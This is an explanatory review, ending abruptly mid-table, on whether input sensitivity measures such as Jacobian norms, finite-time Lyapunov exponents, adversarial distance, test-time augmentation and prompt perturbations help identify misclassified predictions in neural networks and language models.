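To learn which of a network's predictions to distrust, researchers compute its derivative at each test input, since its average sensitivity doesn't distinguish between predictions. They then check whether inputs with larger derivatives are misclassified more often. In experiments on small image datasets, the most sensitive inputs were misclassified more often than the rest. But some misclassified inputs have extremely small derivatives, and a derivative taken at a hidden layer may stop being useful when the network is wide.

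### Ridges in a two-dimensional task

Storm and colleagues began with a problem simple enough to map completely, classifying points in a plane by whether they lay inside or outside a circle. They trained fully connected networks of different widths and depths on 36,000 points and tested them on another 4,000. The hidden units used tanh, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. Each network had a single output unit, trained with squared error to produce +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The networks classified at least 98% of the points correctly.

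The researchers then computed the maximal finite-time Lyapunov exponent at the last hidden layer for inputs throughout the plane. In narrow, deep networks, high exponents formed a ridge along the decision boundary, with much lower values on either side. The most sensitive direction on the ridge pointed straight across the boundary. Physicists use the same kind of ridge to find the lines that separate regions of flow in a moving fluid.

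Training creates this pattern. In a very deep network with random weights, the exponent approaches the same value at every input, so it doesn't distinguish between them. In the preprint, Storm and colleagues trained an eight-layer network with 50 units per layer, starting from weights of three different sizes. The exponents were spread around different values at first, but after training all three distributions were centred near zero. According to the published article, this happens only if the initial exponents are not too large.

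Adding layers made the ridge stand out more, but its height levelled off. To separate the classes, a network must change its output by about 1 over the short distance between neighbouring points on opposite sides of the circle. If that distance is 0.05, the network must amplify input changes about twentyfold, regardless of its depth. Away from the boundary, the network has no classes to separate, and each extra layer shrinks input changes further.

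### Why wide networks lose the ridge

At the centre of the plane, far from the boundary, the measurements of Storm and colleagues suggest that the largest singular value in deep networks is roughly

$$\Lambda_1 \approx N e^{-cL}$$

where $N$ is the number of units per layer, $L$ is the number of hidden layers and $c$ is a constant. Depth therefore lowers the sensitivity away from the boundary, and width raises it. The following values assume $c = 0.5$ and a singular value of 20 on the boundary, both invented for illustration:

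| Units per layer | Hidden layers | Singular value at the centre | Boundary value divided by centre value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.37 | 55 |
| 200 | 8 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 18 | 1.1 |

The ridge disappears when the two singular values are equal, which happens at a critical width of $20e^{cL}$. With these constants, the critical width is about 150 units for 4 layers, 1,100 for 8 and 60,000 for 16. Storm and colleagues say the exact formula may depend on how the networks are trained, but they expect the critical width to rise very steeply with depth.

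Wide networks without a ridge still classify the points correctly. To find out how, the researchers trained only the output weights of networks with two hidden layers, leaving the hidden weights at their random starting values. The misclassification rate fell as the networks got wider, although it stayed above that of fully trained networks. With enough random hidden units, some weighted sum of them separates the classes, so the hidden layers do not have to respond differently to inputs near the boundary.

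### Handwritten digits

Storm and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 16 hidden layers of 20 units and a softmax output, reaching an accuracy of 98.88%. They computed the exponent of each image and compared it with the misclassification rate on the test set and with the predictive entropy. According to the preprint, the entropy came from a deep ensemble of ten networks.

Both the misclassification rate and the entropy rose with the exponent. Storm and colleagues call the correlations strong but report no coefficient in either the preprint or the article.

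The slope of the softmax, described earlier, cannot have produced this result, because the researchers took the Jacobian before the logits. But tanh units could have a similar effect. A tanh unit with output $h$ has slope $1 - h^2$. This equals $4p(1-p)$, where $p = (1+h)/2$ is the output rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and it has the same shape as the slope of a two-class softmax. A network whose hidden units are close to −1 or 1 for clear digits, and closer to 0 for ambiguous ones, would be least sensitive where it is most confident. A ReLU unit does not flatten at high values, so the result might be weaker in a ReLU network.

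The entropy result also suggests that many sensitive images are difficult for this network design in general, since the entropy comes from ten networks, not just the one whose exponent was measured. It does not show that the networks disagree about those images, since they may all be equally unsure.

To see how the exponents are arranged, the researchers inserted a two-unit layer before the output and retrained only that layer and the output layer. They then mapped the training images using the two units' values as coordinates. Each of the ten digits formed its own cluster, with small or negative exponents in the middle and larger positive ones around the edges.

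They also measured the exponent as an adversarial attack changed an image of a 9 in small steps toward the class of 4s. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image neared the decision boundary and then fell. The images along the way were not in the training set, so the pattern is not limited to images the network has learned. According to the article, the attack also tended to move in the direction to which the network was most sensitive.

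Storm and colleagues conclude that ridges of high exponents mark the decision boundaries of the digit classifier. Their evidence is less direct than in the plane. They did not measure how far the test images were from a boundary, and they acknowledge that ridges are hard to locate in 784 dimensions. Panahi and colleagues also gave a counterexample in which a hidden layer is most sensitive away from the boundary. The path from 9 to 4 supports the conclusion, but it is a single path between two similar digits.

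The error curve is also based on very few mistakes. If 98.88% is the accuracy on the 10,000 test images, the network misclassified only 112 of them. For example, if it misclassified 5 of 100 images with exponents in some narrow range, the error rate there would be 5%, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that error rises overall, but not to show the exact shape of the curve.

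The network was unusual for MNIST, which is an easy dataset. It made almost five times as many errors as the best networks cited in the article, which reach 99.77% accuracy. Its layers had only 20 units each, and narrow, deep networks like this had the clearest ridges in the plane. The article states that similar conclusions hold for other architectures and for CIFAR-10, but it refers readers to its supplement for those results and gives no error rates or coefficients for them in the main text.

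### Using the exponent on wider networks

Storm and colleagues repeated the digit experiment with wider layers. As the width grew, the average exponent became positive and the differences in exponent between images shrank towards zero. With 16 layers, the singular values of two images differ by a factor of 5 if their exponents differ by 0.1, but by only 8% if their exponents differ by 0.005.

Small differences in the exponent could still rank the images usefully, because a ranking does not depend on the size of the gaps. But the explanation for the ranking no longer applies. In a narrow network, a high exponent indicates that the hidden layers are separating two classes near that input. In a very wide one, the output layer does most of the separating, so the remaining differences in the exponent may have little to do with the boundary. Storm and colleagues say that the two ways of learning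 lead to qualitatively different errors and uncertainties, but they plot error and entropy only for the network with 20 units per layer.

The classifier's output can still be more sensitive at some inputs than at others after the hidden layer loses its ridge. For example, an invented network could have one input $x$, between −1.5 and 1.5, and two hidden units that compute $\cos x$ and $\sin x$. Their derivatives are $-\sin x$ and $\cos x$, whose squares always sum to 1, so the hidden layer has a sensitivity of 1 at every input. If the output is the second hidden unit, $\sin x$, with the boundary at $x = 0$, its slope is 1 on the boundary, 0.54 at $x = 1$ and 0.07 at $x = 1.5$. The output therefore has a ridge at the boundary that the hidden layer's exponent does not show.

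For a wide network, taking the Jacobian of the output probabilities is therefore safer. A developer using the hidden-layer exponent on a new network should first check that it varies across inputs and rises with error on labelled data. Comparing networks of different widths by their average exponent would be even riskier, because the average increases with width, yet some of the largest networks in Novak and colleagues' experiments generalized best.

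### Errors with very small derivatives

Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm of the probabilities for single test images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each dataset, they picked five fully connected networks at random from those that had fitted the training set perfectly, or almost perfectly for CIFAR-100. The networks had 2 to 30 layers of 50 to 1,000 units. They then plotted the norm against the cross-entropy loss for 1,000 random test images.

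Most of the images with the highest norms were misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms far below those of correctly classified ones. Networks trained with squared error instead of cross-entropy showed a similar but noisier pattern.

Both findings follow from how the norm depends on the probabilities. If the logit gradients are perpendicular and all have length $\sqrt{M}$, and only two classes have any noticeable probability, $p$ and $1-p$, the norm is $2p(1-p)\sqrt{M}$:

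| Probabilities of the two classes | Norm divided by $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.18 |
| 0.999 and 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 0.999999 and 0.000001 | 0.000002 |

An image near the top of the table is almost tied between two classes. If the two are equally likely to be correct, the network is right at most half the time, and less often if the correct class is sometimes neither of them. For example, if one of the two is correct for 80% of such images, the network misclassifies 60% of them. This is how the network can misclassify the majority of the most sensitive images, and not just a larger share than average.

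The norm does not depend on which class is correct, so an image that the network puts in the wrong class with a probability of 0.999999 has a norm about 90,000 times smaller than one it classifies correctly with a probability of 0.9. Probabilities as extreme as 0.999999 are common in networks that have fitted their training sets almost perfectly, as all the networks in these plots had.

Flagging the most sensitive images would therefore miss the confident errors, even if most of the flagged images were misclassified. Novak and colleagues show the points in scatter plots but do not report what share of the errors had low norms. They describe the norm as promising for estimating confidence and choosing which inputs to label, but did not test it for either.

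Storm and colleagues' digit experiment may contain similar errors that are hard to see, because their curve shows the misclassification rate among images with a given exponent. A few mistakes among thousands of low-exponent images would hardly raise the curve, whereas a scatter plot would show each one as a separate point.

### Neural differential equations and other designs

A neural ODE moves each input continuously through space, and a final linear layer classifies its final position. A residual network, a common type of image classifier in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can be seen as the same process in a few large steps. In *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Wöhrer trained two neural ODEs on 4,000 points from the two-moons dataset. One followed the same rule of motion throughout, and the other switched between five simpler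 rules. Both classified the points accurately.

The ridge of high exponents followed the decision boundary in both models, with slight deviations in places because the exponent leaves out the final linear layer, which also affects where the boundary lies. In the first model, the ridge took on the boundary's curved shape only about halfway through the process. By analogy, an exponent taken at an early layer of an ordinary network may not indicate where the boundary is.

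Kuehn and Wöhrer then added a penalty on high exponents to the training loss. When they applied it to the whole process in the first model, the exponents fell by nearly the same amount almost everywhere, but the predictions hardly changed because the final layer compensated. The process lasts 10 units of time, so lowering every exponent by 0.1 reduces the stretching by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, and a final layer with weights 2.7 times as large would restore the original output. Two models can therefore classify almost identically with very different exponents, so a threshold set for one model's exponents cannot be reused for the other.

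Penalising only the first two units of time removed the ridge near the centre of the plane and widened the band of inputs for which the model's confidence was close to 50%. Kuehn and Wöhrer report that the model remained as accurate. Among the inputs of a single model, high sensitivity usually goes with high uncertainty. Here, the penalty made the model less sensitive but uncertain about more inputs, because its output changed more gradually from one class to the other.

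These experiments used only two-dimensional inputs, and Kuehn and Wöhrer leave images for later work. They also describe *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (Vock and Meisel, 2025), which examined Lyapunov exponents across network designs and linked good performance to exponents close to zero. That study compared networks rather than inputs, and its result would mean that a network can be too insensitive as well as too sensitive. Storm and colleagues say their own method might extend to residual networks and transformers, but leave the question open.

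### Derivatives with respect to the weights

Some uncertainty scores instead use the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's weights. This derivative measures how strongly the network would have to adjust its weights to fit a given label for the input, whereas the Jacobian measures how the output changes with the input. Both are often called gradients, so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

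The classifier with logits $z_A = 3x_1$ and $z_B = x_2$ shows how they differ. Its weights form a matrix with the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). If the predicted class serves as the label, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the weights is $(p - y)x^\top$, where $y$ is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the other. The sizes of the two derivatives at three inputs are:

| Input | Jacobian norm of the probabilities | Norm of the weight gradient |
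|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1.12 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| (3, 3) | 0.011 | 0.015 |

The last two inputs are in the same order on both measures, because both derivatives shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. The first input lies on the decision boundary, where the probabilities are highly sensitive to the input, but its weight gradient is zero because the weights are multiplied by an input of zero. The two measures probably agree more often in practice. Storm and colleagues cite earlier work which found that a network's output is also especially sensitive to its weights near decision boundaries.

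The correct label is unknown when a classifier is in use, so computing a weight gradient requires a substitute label. Lee and AlRegib (2020), in *Gradients as a Measure of Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, used a label that marks every class as correct. They reasoned that a network would need larger weight changes to fit this label if the image was also unfamiliar. For each image, they computed the squared length of the gradient for each set of weights in an 18-layer residual network, then trained a small second network to recognise unfamiliar images from these values.

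For a network trained on CIFAR-10, ranking inputs by the derivative separated CIFAR-10 test images from photographs of house numbers with an area under the ROC curve of 0.998, compared with 0.883 for the classifier's confidence. For TinyImageNet, a collection of more varied photographs, the figures were 0.932 and 0.901, while a rival method based on the network's internal activations reached 0.997. The comparison with confidence is uneven because the second network was trained on examples from the same unfamiliar datasets it was later tested on.

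Lee and AlRegib also tested whether their method could detect corrupted images. On CIFAR-10 images with the mildest added noise, the area was above 0.999. On traffic signs, it was 0.502 with the mildest noise, which is no better than chance, and 0.948 with the strongest.

None of these tests measures how well the weight gradient separates wrong predictions from right ones on ordinary test images. A network can correctly classify an unfamiliar image, such as a slightly noisy traffic sign, and misclassify a clean one. The results therefore do not support the claim that inputs with a large Jacobian are misclassified more often, even though both methods use the size of a gradient.

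## Single inputs tested with actual perturbations

A derivative can be almost zero at an input just short of a decision boundary. To learn whether a prediction survives a change of realistic size, researchers have to make the change and run the network again. Two invented classifiers of the two-class form used earlier, with different values of the steepness $\alpha$, show the difference:

| | Steep classifier, α = 50 | Gentle classifier, α = 2 |
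|---|---|---|
| Distance of the input from the boundary | 0.3 | 2 |
| Slope of the probability | 0.000015 | 0.035 |
| Predictions changed by noise with σ = 0.3 | 16% | practically none |

The steep classifier's prediction could change more easily than the gentle classifier's, even though the slope at the gentle classifier's input is more than 2,000 times as large. Multiplying a network's logits by a constant changes its slopes but not its decision boundary, so tests that check whether predictions change don't depend on logit scale.

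Perturbation tests don't solve the problem of confident errors, because an input far inside the region of the wrong class keeps the same prediction under any small change.

Testing finite changes can also take much more computation than calculating derivatives. The full Jacobian of a ten-class network requires ten backward passes per input. Testing altered copies requires one forward pass per copy, and the number of copies can range from a dozen to several thousand. Searching for the nearest input that the network classifies differently takes hundreds of forward and backward passes, and the steps must run in sequence.

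### Distance to the nearest change of class

Qin and colleagues ran such a search on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it succeeded on every image. They allowed up to three rounds of 500 steps per image, or at most 15 million steps for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

They then ordered the images by adversarial distance and split them into ten equal groups. Accuracy and confidence were both lower in the groups with shorter distances, but confidence fell by less. Average confidence exceeded accuracy in every group on all three datasets, and the gap was generally largest among the images easiest to attack. Among the images hardest to attack, the calibration error was close to zero.

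A network's confidence therefore partly indicates which images are sensitive, but usually not well enough. Qin and colleagues expected this because earlier work had found that deep networks are often overconfident.

ImageNet was a partial exception, because the group with the shortest distances was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set reduced overfitting, but they did not test this. The exception may also have a simpler cause. When two classes are almost tied, a network picks the right one of the two about half the time, and its confidence is about half their combined probability, whatever the scale of its logits. Suppose the correct value of $\alpha$ in the two-class example is 2 but the network has learned 4. Its confidence is then correct at the boundary, 15 percentage points too high at a distance of 0.5, and only 2 points too high at a distance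 of 2. Overconfidence would therefore peak a short distance from the boundary, and the calibration of the shortest-distance group would depend on how far from the boundary it extends.

Qin and colleagues also trained each network five times and measured how much the predicted probabilities for an image varied between runs. On all three datasets, the variance was much higher for images with short adversarial distances. This fits the argument that when the decision boundary shifts slightly, the probabilities change most for images near it. The variance is also more direct evidence of disagreement between networks than the predictive entropy that Storm and colleagues used.

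These results are averages over groups of at least a thousand images, plotted without correlation coefficients. They show that error and instability rise as the distance shrinks, but not how many errors a user would catch by flagging the images with the shortest distances.

### Training with adversarial distance

Qin and colleagues used their finding to improve calibration. Their method builds on label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class a probability slightly below 1. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Their method divides the training images into ten groups by adversarial distance and gives each group its own smoothing strength. After each pass through the training set, it checks the matching groups in a separate validation set and lowers the correct-class target for any group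 where confidence exceeds accuracy. Grouping by confidence would work poorly, because a network that has fitted its training set is nearly 100% confident on all of it.

The calibration errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Adaptive smoothing, all images in one group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
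| Adaptive smoothing, ten groups by distance | 0.64 | 2.27 |
| Ensemble of ordinary networks | 0.90 | 2.21 |

The two versions of adaptive smoothing differ only in the grouping, so adversarial distance helps identify where a network is overconfident. The method made the network's confidence more accurate, but classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed at 79.2%.

### Altered copies of an image

Test-time augmentation requires less computation. It makes a fixed set of harmless alterations to an input, such as small shifts, and checks how the network classifies the altered copies. Bahat and Shakhnarovich (2020), in *Classification Confidence Estimation with Test-Time Data-Augmentation*, used between 13 and 40 alterations per image, depending on the dataset. They averaged the softmax probabilities over the copies and used the average for the originally predicted class as a score.

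To evaluate the score, they withheld the lowest-scoring predictions and measured the error rate among the rest, at every possible cut-off. They summarized the results as a number from 0 for the worst possible ranking to 100 for a perfect one. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, ranking by ordinary confidence gave 69.0 and ranking by the score gave 83.9. The gains on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were between 1.1 and 1.4 points.

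The score reflects the size of the predicted probability as well as its sensitivity. An image that gets a probability of 0.6 on every copy scores lower than one whose probability varies between 0.7 and 0.99, even though the first is more stable. The experiment therefore supports using altered copies to find errors, but it does not establish a correlation between sensitivity and error.

The choice of alteration also matters. Bahat and Shakhnarovich ranked predictions by the network's confidence on a single altered copy of each image. Mirroring the image hardly changed the result on CIFAR-100 (from 85.8 to 85.3) but lowered it sharply on SVHN (from 68.1 to 38.6), since a mirrored digit is not a natural digit. Swapping the colour channels did little harm on SVHN but lowered the result on CIFAR-100 to 63.4.

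Training a network to ignore an alteration can make that alteration less useful for finding the network's errors. On STL-10, another set of small photographs, adding a mirrored copy raised the summary score by 1.4 points for a network that had not seen mirrored images in training, but by only 0.3 points for one that had.

Test-time augmentation averages predictions over altered copies of an image and assumes that this average stays close to the prediction on the original. *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better* (2026) reports that this assumption fails systematically on small medical images of tissue, skin lesions and blood cells, and that the method can make classification worse. If an alteration shifts predictions in the same direction for most images, a changed prediction may reflect the alteration more than uncertainty about the original image.

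Testing with random noise avoids the need to choose natural alterations, but less evidence relates noise sensitivity directly to errors. *A Noise-Sensitivity-Analysis-Based Test Prioritization Technique for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) compares noise sensitivity with class probabilities, using two networks and four image datasets. Differences between the probabilities ranked images by noise sensitivity better than entropy or variance did, which links sensitivity to uncertainty but not to errors.

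### What counts as a small change to a text

Words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts the way pixels can, so researchers who study text have to decide which edits count as small. Their definitions differ considerably.

Hahn (2021), in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks*, measures sensitivity as the number of separate parts of a text that can each be changed alone to change the output. Replacing one word reverses the sentiment of "the film was good", but a single replacement may not be enough in a long review with five compliments. Across 15 language tasks, sensitivity was higher on the more challenging ones, and within a task it predicted which inputs were hard for simple models.

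Changing "good" to "bad" changes the correct class, so a classifier that gets both sentences right must be sensitive to the change. Small image perturbations rarely change the correct class. High sensitivity in Hahn's sense can therefore be a property of the task rather than a defect of the classifier.

With large language models, researchers can change the prompt around a text without changing the text itself. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025) counts a reworded prompt as a variant if its similarity to the original exceeds a chosen threshold and the information requested is the same. Its tests include question answering, where correct responses don't come from a fixed list of classes.

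### Changed prompts and single predictions

In *On the Relation between Sensitivity and Accuracy in In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2022) tested how prompt changes affect predictions on ten text classification datasets. In in-context learning, a language model receives an instruction, a few labelled examples and a new text to classify, and its weights stay fixed. The researchers used other human-written instructions for the same task, altered the instruction automatically by dropping words and paraphrasing, or reordered the examples. They measured sensitivity as the share of these prompt changes that changed the predicted class.

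They first had to correct for label bias, a model's tendency to predict one class whatever the prompt, which makes its predictions look stable. The correction groups the model's outputs into clusters and matches each cluster to a class. This roughly doubled the measured sensitivity. After the correction, a new human-written instruction changed the predicted class 43% of the time for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 50% of the time for GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

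The average Pearson correlations between sensitivity and accuracy were:

| Change to the prompt | GPT-J | GPT-Neo |
|---|---|---|
| Another human-written instruction | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Automatic changes to the instruction | −0.38 | −0.28 |
| Examples in another order | −0.40 | −0.35 |

For example, the correlation would be about −0.4 if half the predictions were sensitive, and 40% of the sensitive predictions and 80% of the stable ones were correct. Sensitivity would then help in choosing which predictions to check, but one in five stable predictions would still be wrong. The correlations behind the averages also vary widely between datasets. For GPT-J, reordering the examples gave a correlation of −0.82 on DBpedia, a topic classification dataset, while new human-written instructions gave 0.04 on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset.

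Chen and colleagues also found that withholding the most sensitive predictions worked better than using the model's own probabilities to choose which to withhold. They stress that the relationship is only a correlation with an unclear cause. Some instructions for the same task are also slightly different questions, such as whether a review is positive or whether its writer would recommend the product. Both models date from 2021 and are small by current standards, so the size of the correlation may differ in newer ones.

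### Averages over prompts and models

Lu, Schuff and Gurevych (2023), in *How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?*, kept the prompt and replaced parts of the text to be classified. For an original text and $n$ altered versions, they defined sensitivity as

$$s = 1 - \frac{f_m}{n+1}$$

where $f_m$ is the number of times the most common prediction occurs. If 7 of 10 predictions agree, $s$ is 0.3. They tested six language models with several kinds of prompt on five language-understanding and reasoning tasks.

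The correlation between average accuracy and average sensitivity was −0.88, far stronger than in the experiments of Chen and colleagues. But each data point represents a model and a prompt, not a single input. Some prompts also stated the correct answer. A model that copies the answer is accurate and insensitive to changes in the text, which strengthens the correlation but doesn't help find errors in ordinary use.

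The correlation of −0.88 also depends on how Lu and colleagues selected the models' answers. They sampled from the most probable next words. With sampling, a model that gives two classes equal probability can give different answers to identical texts, so $s$ partly measures uncertainty. Always taking the most probable word instead weakened the correlation to −0.55.

Within a single model, the less sensitive prompt was sometimes the less accurate one. Adding relevant knowledge to the prompt lowered GPT-3.5's sensitivity on a set of common-sense questions from 0.31 to 0.20, but its accuracy also fell, from 80% to 75%. For a small Flan-T5 model, the same change raised sensitivity from 0.23 to 0.31 and accuracy from 26% to 76%.

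Prompt sensitivity may come partly from poorly written prompts. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts with prompts that state the task and list the possible classes, using ten prompts of each kind, three datasets and six Llama models. With a minimal prompt, a model may assign tiny probabilities to all the class names, so a difference as small as 0.00002 versus 0.00001 can decide the prediction.

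For the base version of Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, clear instructions raised average accuracy from 44% to 57% and reduced the standard deviation across prompts from 14.4 to 0.6 percentage points. But on AG News, a set of news articles, the base models did worse with instructions. Adding two labelled examples per class often helped more than adding instructions. With minimal prompts, the examples raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 on movie reviews from 85% to 95% and cut the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4 points.

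Pecher and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and found that the type of prompt made little difference to these classifiers. The differences between prompt types appeared mainly in the final layers. A sensitive prediction may therefore come from a vague prompt, even if the model has the information it needs to classify the text.

The study measures sensitivity as the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, which does not apply to single inputs. Two prompts that each give 80% accuracy have a standard deviation of zero, but if they fail on entirely different texts, the model's answer changes between right and wrong on 40% of the texts. The study also reports a correlation of up to 0.757 between accuracy and the values the model gives to the class names, but this correlation does not involve sensitivity.

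### Perturbations combined with an ensemble

A text can also change by a small amount if researchers alter the numbers that represent it inside the model. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, do this to decide which predictions a human expert should review. Their score applies to two-class problems and uses $M$ models and $S$ perturbed versions $v_j$ of an input $x$, all at the same distance $\sigma$ from it:

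$$c(x) = \left|\bar f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{1}{MS}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\left|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\right|$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to one of the classes, and $\bar f(x)$ is the average over the models. The first term is the ensemble's margin, and the second is how much the perturbations change the models' probabilities on average. If the ensemble's average is 0.85, the score is 0.30 when the perturbations change the probabilities by 0.05 and 0.10 when they change them by 0.25. Predictions that score below a chosen threshold go to the expert. With ten models and 100 perturbations, computing the score takes 1,010 forward passes per input.

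Banerjee and colleagues treat the ensemble as a random sample from a larger set of models with nearly equal accuracy, known as a Rashomon set. They prove that a small ensemble is likely to reproduce a high score from the full set, under two main conditions. At the input in question, every model's probability must lie within some $d$ of the set's average. Each model's probability must also change by no more than $\eta\sigma$ under the perturbations, where $\eta$ is a local Lipschitz constant. If the full set's score is at least $\beta$, the ensemble's score is then at least $\beta - t$ with a probability of at least

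$$1 - 2e^{-Mt^2/8d^2} - 2e^{-St^2/8\eta^2\sigma^2} - 2e^{-Mt^2/8\eta^2\sigma^2}$$

When $t$, $d$ and $\eta\sigma$ are all 0.1 and there are 100 perturbations, the guaranteed probability is 91% for 30 models. For ten models, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. The experiments used a stricter tolerance, $t = 0.01$. With the other values unchanged, any guarantee would require more than 1,400 models and more than 1,400 perturbations. Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative, so the evidence that small ensembles work in practice comes from their experiments.

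The researchers fine-tuned language models for two text tasks (judging the sentiment of movie reviews and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing) and two tasks using tables of personal or financial data. For each combination of model and dataset, they kept 100 versions whose error rates were within 3 percentage points of the best. They then drew 500 random ensembles of each size from 1 to 30 models. The perturbations were small compared with the typical distance between an input and its nearest neighbour in the training data.

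On the sentence pairs, using the language model BERT, the share of errors that escaped review was:

| Models in the ensemble | Errors that escaped review |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 40% |
| 3 | about 25% |
| 100 | about 15% |

Most of the improvement from adding models beyond the first three came by the tenth. However, Banerjee and colleagues set the threshold so that the share of predictions experts reviewed could exceed the ensemble's error rate by up to 15 percentage points. The full ensemble was wrong on about 17% of the pairs, so experts might have to check 32%, a considerable workload. Of 1,000 pairs, they would then see about 148 of the 174 errors, along with 176 correct predictions.

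The score also tracked disagreement among the 100 models better than either the margin or the local variability did alone, so perturbations add information about whether another model would give the same answer. It is less clear whether they add as much information about errors, because Banerjee and colleagues did not set out to compare review policies, and the margin alone might catch many of the same mistakes.

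Models can also agree and still be wrong, as Banerjee and colleagues emphasise. In the 26 or so errors that escape review, the ensemble favours the wrong class by a comfortable margin, and small perturbations hardly affect that margin. All 100 models started from the same pretrained BERT and learned from the same examples, so they can share a mistake. A larger ensemble brings the score closer to that of the full set, but it cannot reveal an error that the whole set makes consistently.

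## Whether sensitivity adds anything to the classifier's own confidence

A classifier outputs its confidence with every prediction, and low confidence already identifies many errors. Measuring sensitivity takes additional computation, so it is worth doing only if it helps find errors that confidence misses. Testing this requires comparing inputs with equal confidence and checking whether the more sensitive ones are wrong more often. A correlation between sensitivity and error is not enough, because sensitive inputs usually have low confidence too. On ordinary test images, sensitivity to mild changes such as small rotations adds almost nothing. The evidence for adversarial distance is mixed. Sensitivity can help when noise or an attack has made the confidence misleading.

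### Comparing inputs with equal confidence

Suppose a classifier makes 1,000 predictions, 800 with a confidence of 0.95 and 200 with a confidence of 0.6. A researcher alters each input slightly and calls it sensitive if the predicted class changes. These invented counts show what might happen:

| Confidence | Sensitive inputs | Errors among them | Stable inputs | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
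| 0.95 | 100 | 5 (5%) | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| 0.6 | 150 | 60 (40%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| All | 250 | 65 (26%) | 750 | 55 (7%) |

Overall, the classifier is wrong about 3.5 times as often on sensitive inputs as on stable ones. Within each confidence group, however, sensitive and stable inputs have the same error rate. Sensitivity seems useful only because the classifier has low confidence on 60% of the sensitive inputs, compared with 7% of the stable ones.

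Splitting the inputs by confidence in this way is called stratification. The groups have to be narrow. If one group covered confidences from 0.5 to 0.7, its sensitive inputs might be wrong more often just because their confidence was closer to 0.5.

Partial correlation avoids the groups. If $r_{SE}$ is the correlation between sensitivity and error, and $r_{SC}$ and $r_{EC}$ are their correlations with confidence, the partial correlation is

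$$r_{SE\cdot C} = \frac{r_{SE} - r_{SC}\,r_{EC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{SC}^2)(1-r_{EC}^2)}}$$

In the table, $r_{SE}$ is 0.25, $r_{SC}$ is −0.58 and $r_{EC}$ is −0.43. The product of the last two is also 0.25, so the partial correlation is zero. The formula removes only the linear effect of confidence, so the partial correlation may mean little if the relationship is curved.

A third check is to fit two error detectors, one using confidence alone and one using both confidence and sensitivity, and compare them on new labelled inputs. Comparing sensitivity alone with confidence alone is not enough, because the weaker signal can still catch errors that the stronger one misses.

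In the two-class classifier analysed earlier, slope adds no information beyond the classifier's confidence, because inputs with equal confidence have equal slopes. Perturbation tests could in principle add some, since they evaluate the classifier at other inputs.

### What has to happen for a prediction to change

Kalita and Singh studied this question for their six mild image changes. Their consistency score combines the share $S$ of changes that preserve the predicted class with the average change $D$ in the classifier's highest probability:

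$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}S + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-D)$$

If five of the six changes preserve the class and the highest probability moves by 0.08 on average, the score is 0.88.

They prove that a prediction can change only if the logits move far enough relative to the logit margin. Suppose the two largest logits are 5 and 3, a margin of 2. For the second class to overtake the first, the fall in one logit and the rise in the other must add up to at least 2. The shortest movement that achieves this lowers the first by 1 and raises the second by 1, which has a length of $\sqrt{2}$. In general, if $\gamma$ is the margin and $\Delta$ is the vector of changes in the logits, the prediction can change only if

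$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|$$

A user already knows the margin from the original prediction, so only the movement of the logits could add information. Kalita and Singh prove that it adds none if, among inputs with the same logits, the movement is unrelated to whether the prediction is correct. In that case, no score that combines the logits with $S$ and $D$ can rank errors better than the best score computed from the logits alone. The condition may not hold for a given network and set of images, so it has to be tested.

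The inequality also gives a way to identify some stable predictions without altering the new images. Kalita and Singh apply the six changes to a separate set of images, which need no labels, and compute $\sqrt{2}$ times the largest logit movement for each. They set a threshold that about 95% of these values do not exceed. If a new image comes from the same source, there is at most a 5% chance that its margin exceeds the threshold and one of the six changes still alters its prediction. In 84 runs, this happened to no more than 0.3% of images. The margins of 23% of images exceeded the threshold, and the classifiers were right on 98.9% of these, compared with 82.6% of the rest.

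### Results on ordinary images

Kalita and Singh ran 201 evaluations on CIFAR-10, STL-10, photographs of natural and urban scenes, and retinal scans. They compared the consistency score with confidence, the logit margin, entropy and several other scores that need only the original prediction. The areas under the ROC curve for detecting errors were:

| Networks | Evaluations | Confidence | Consistency score | Share of predictions kept, $S$ |
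|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks with a new output layer | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 | 0.700 |
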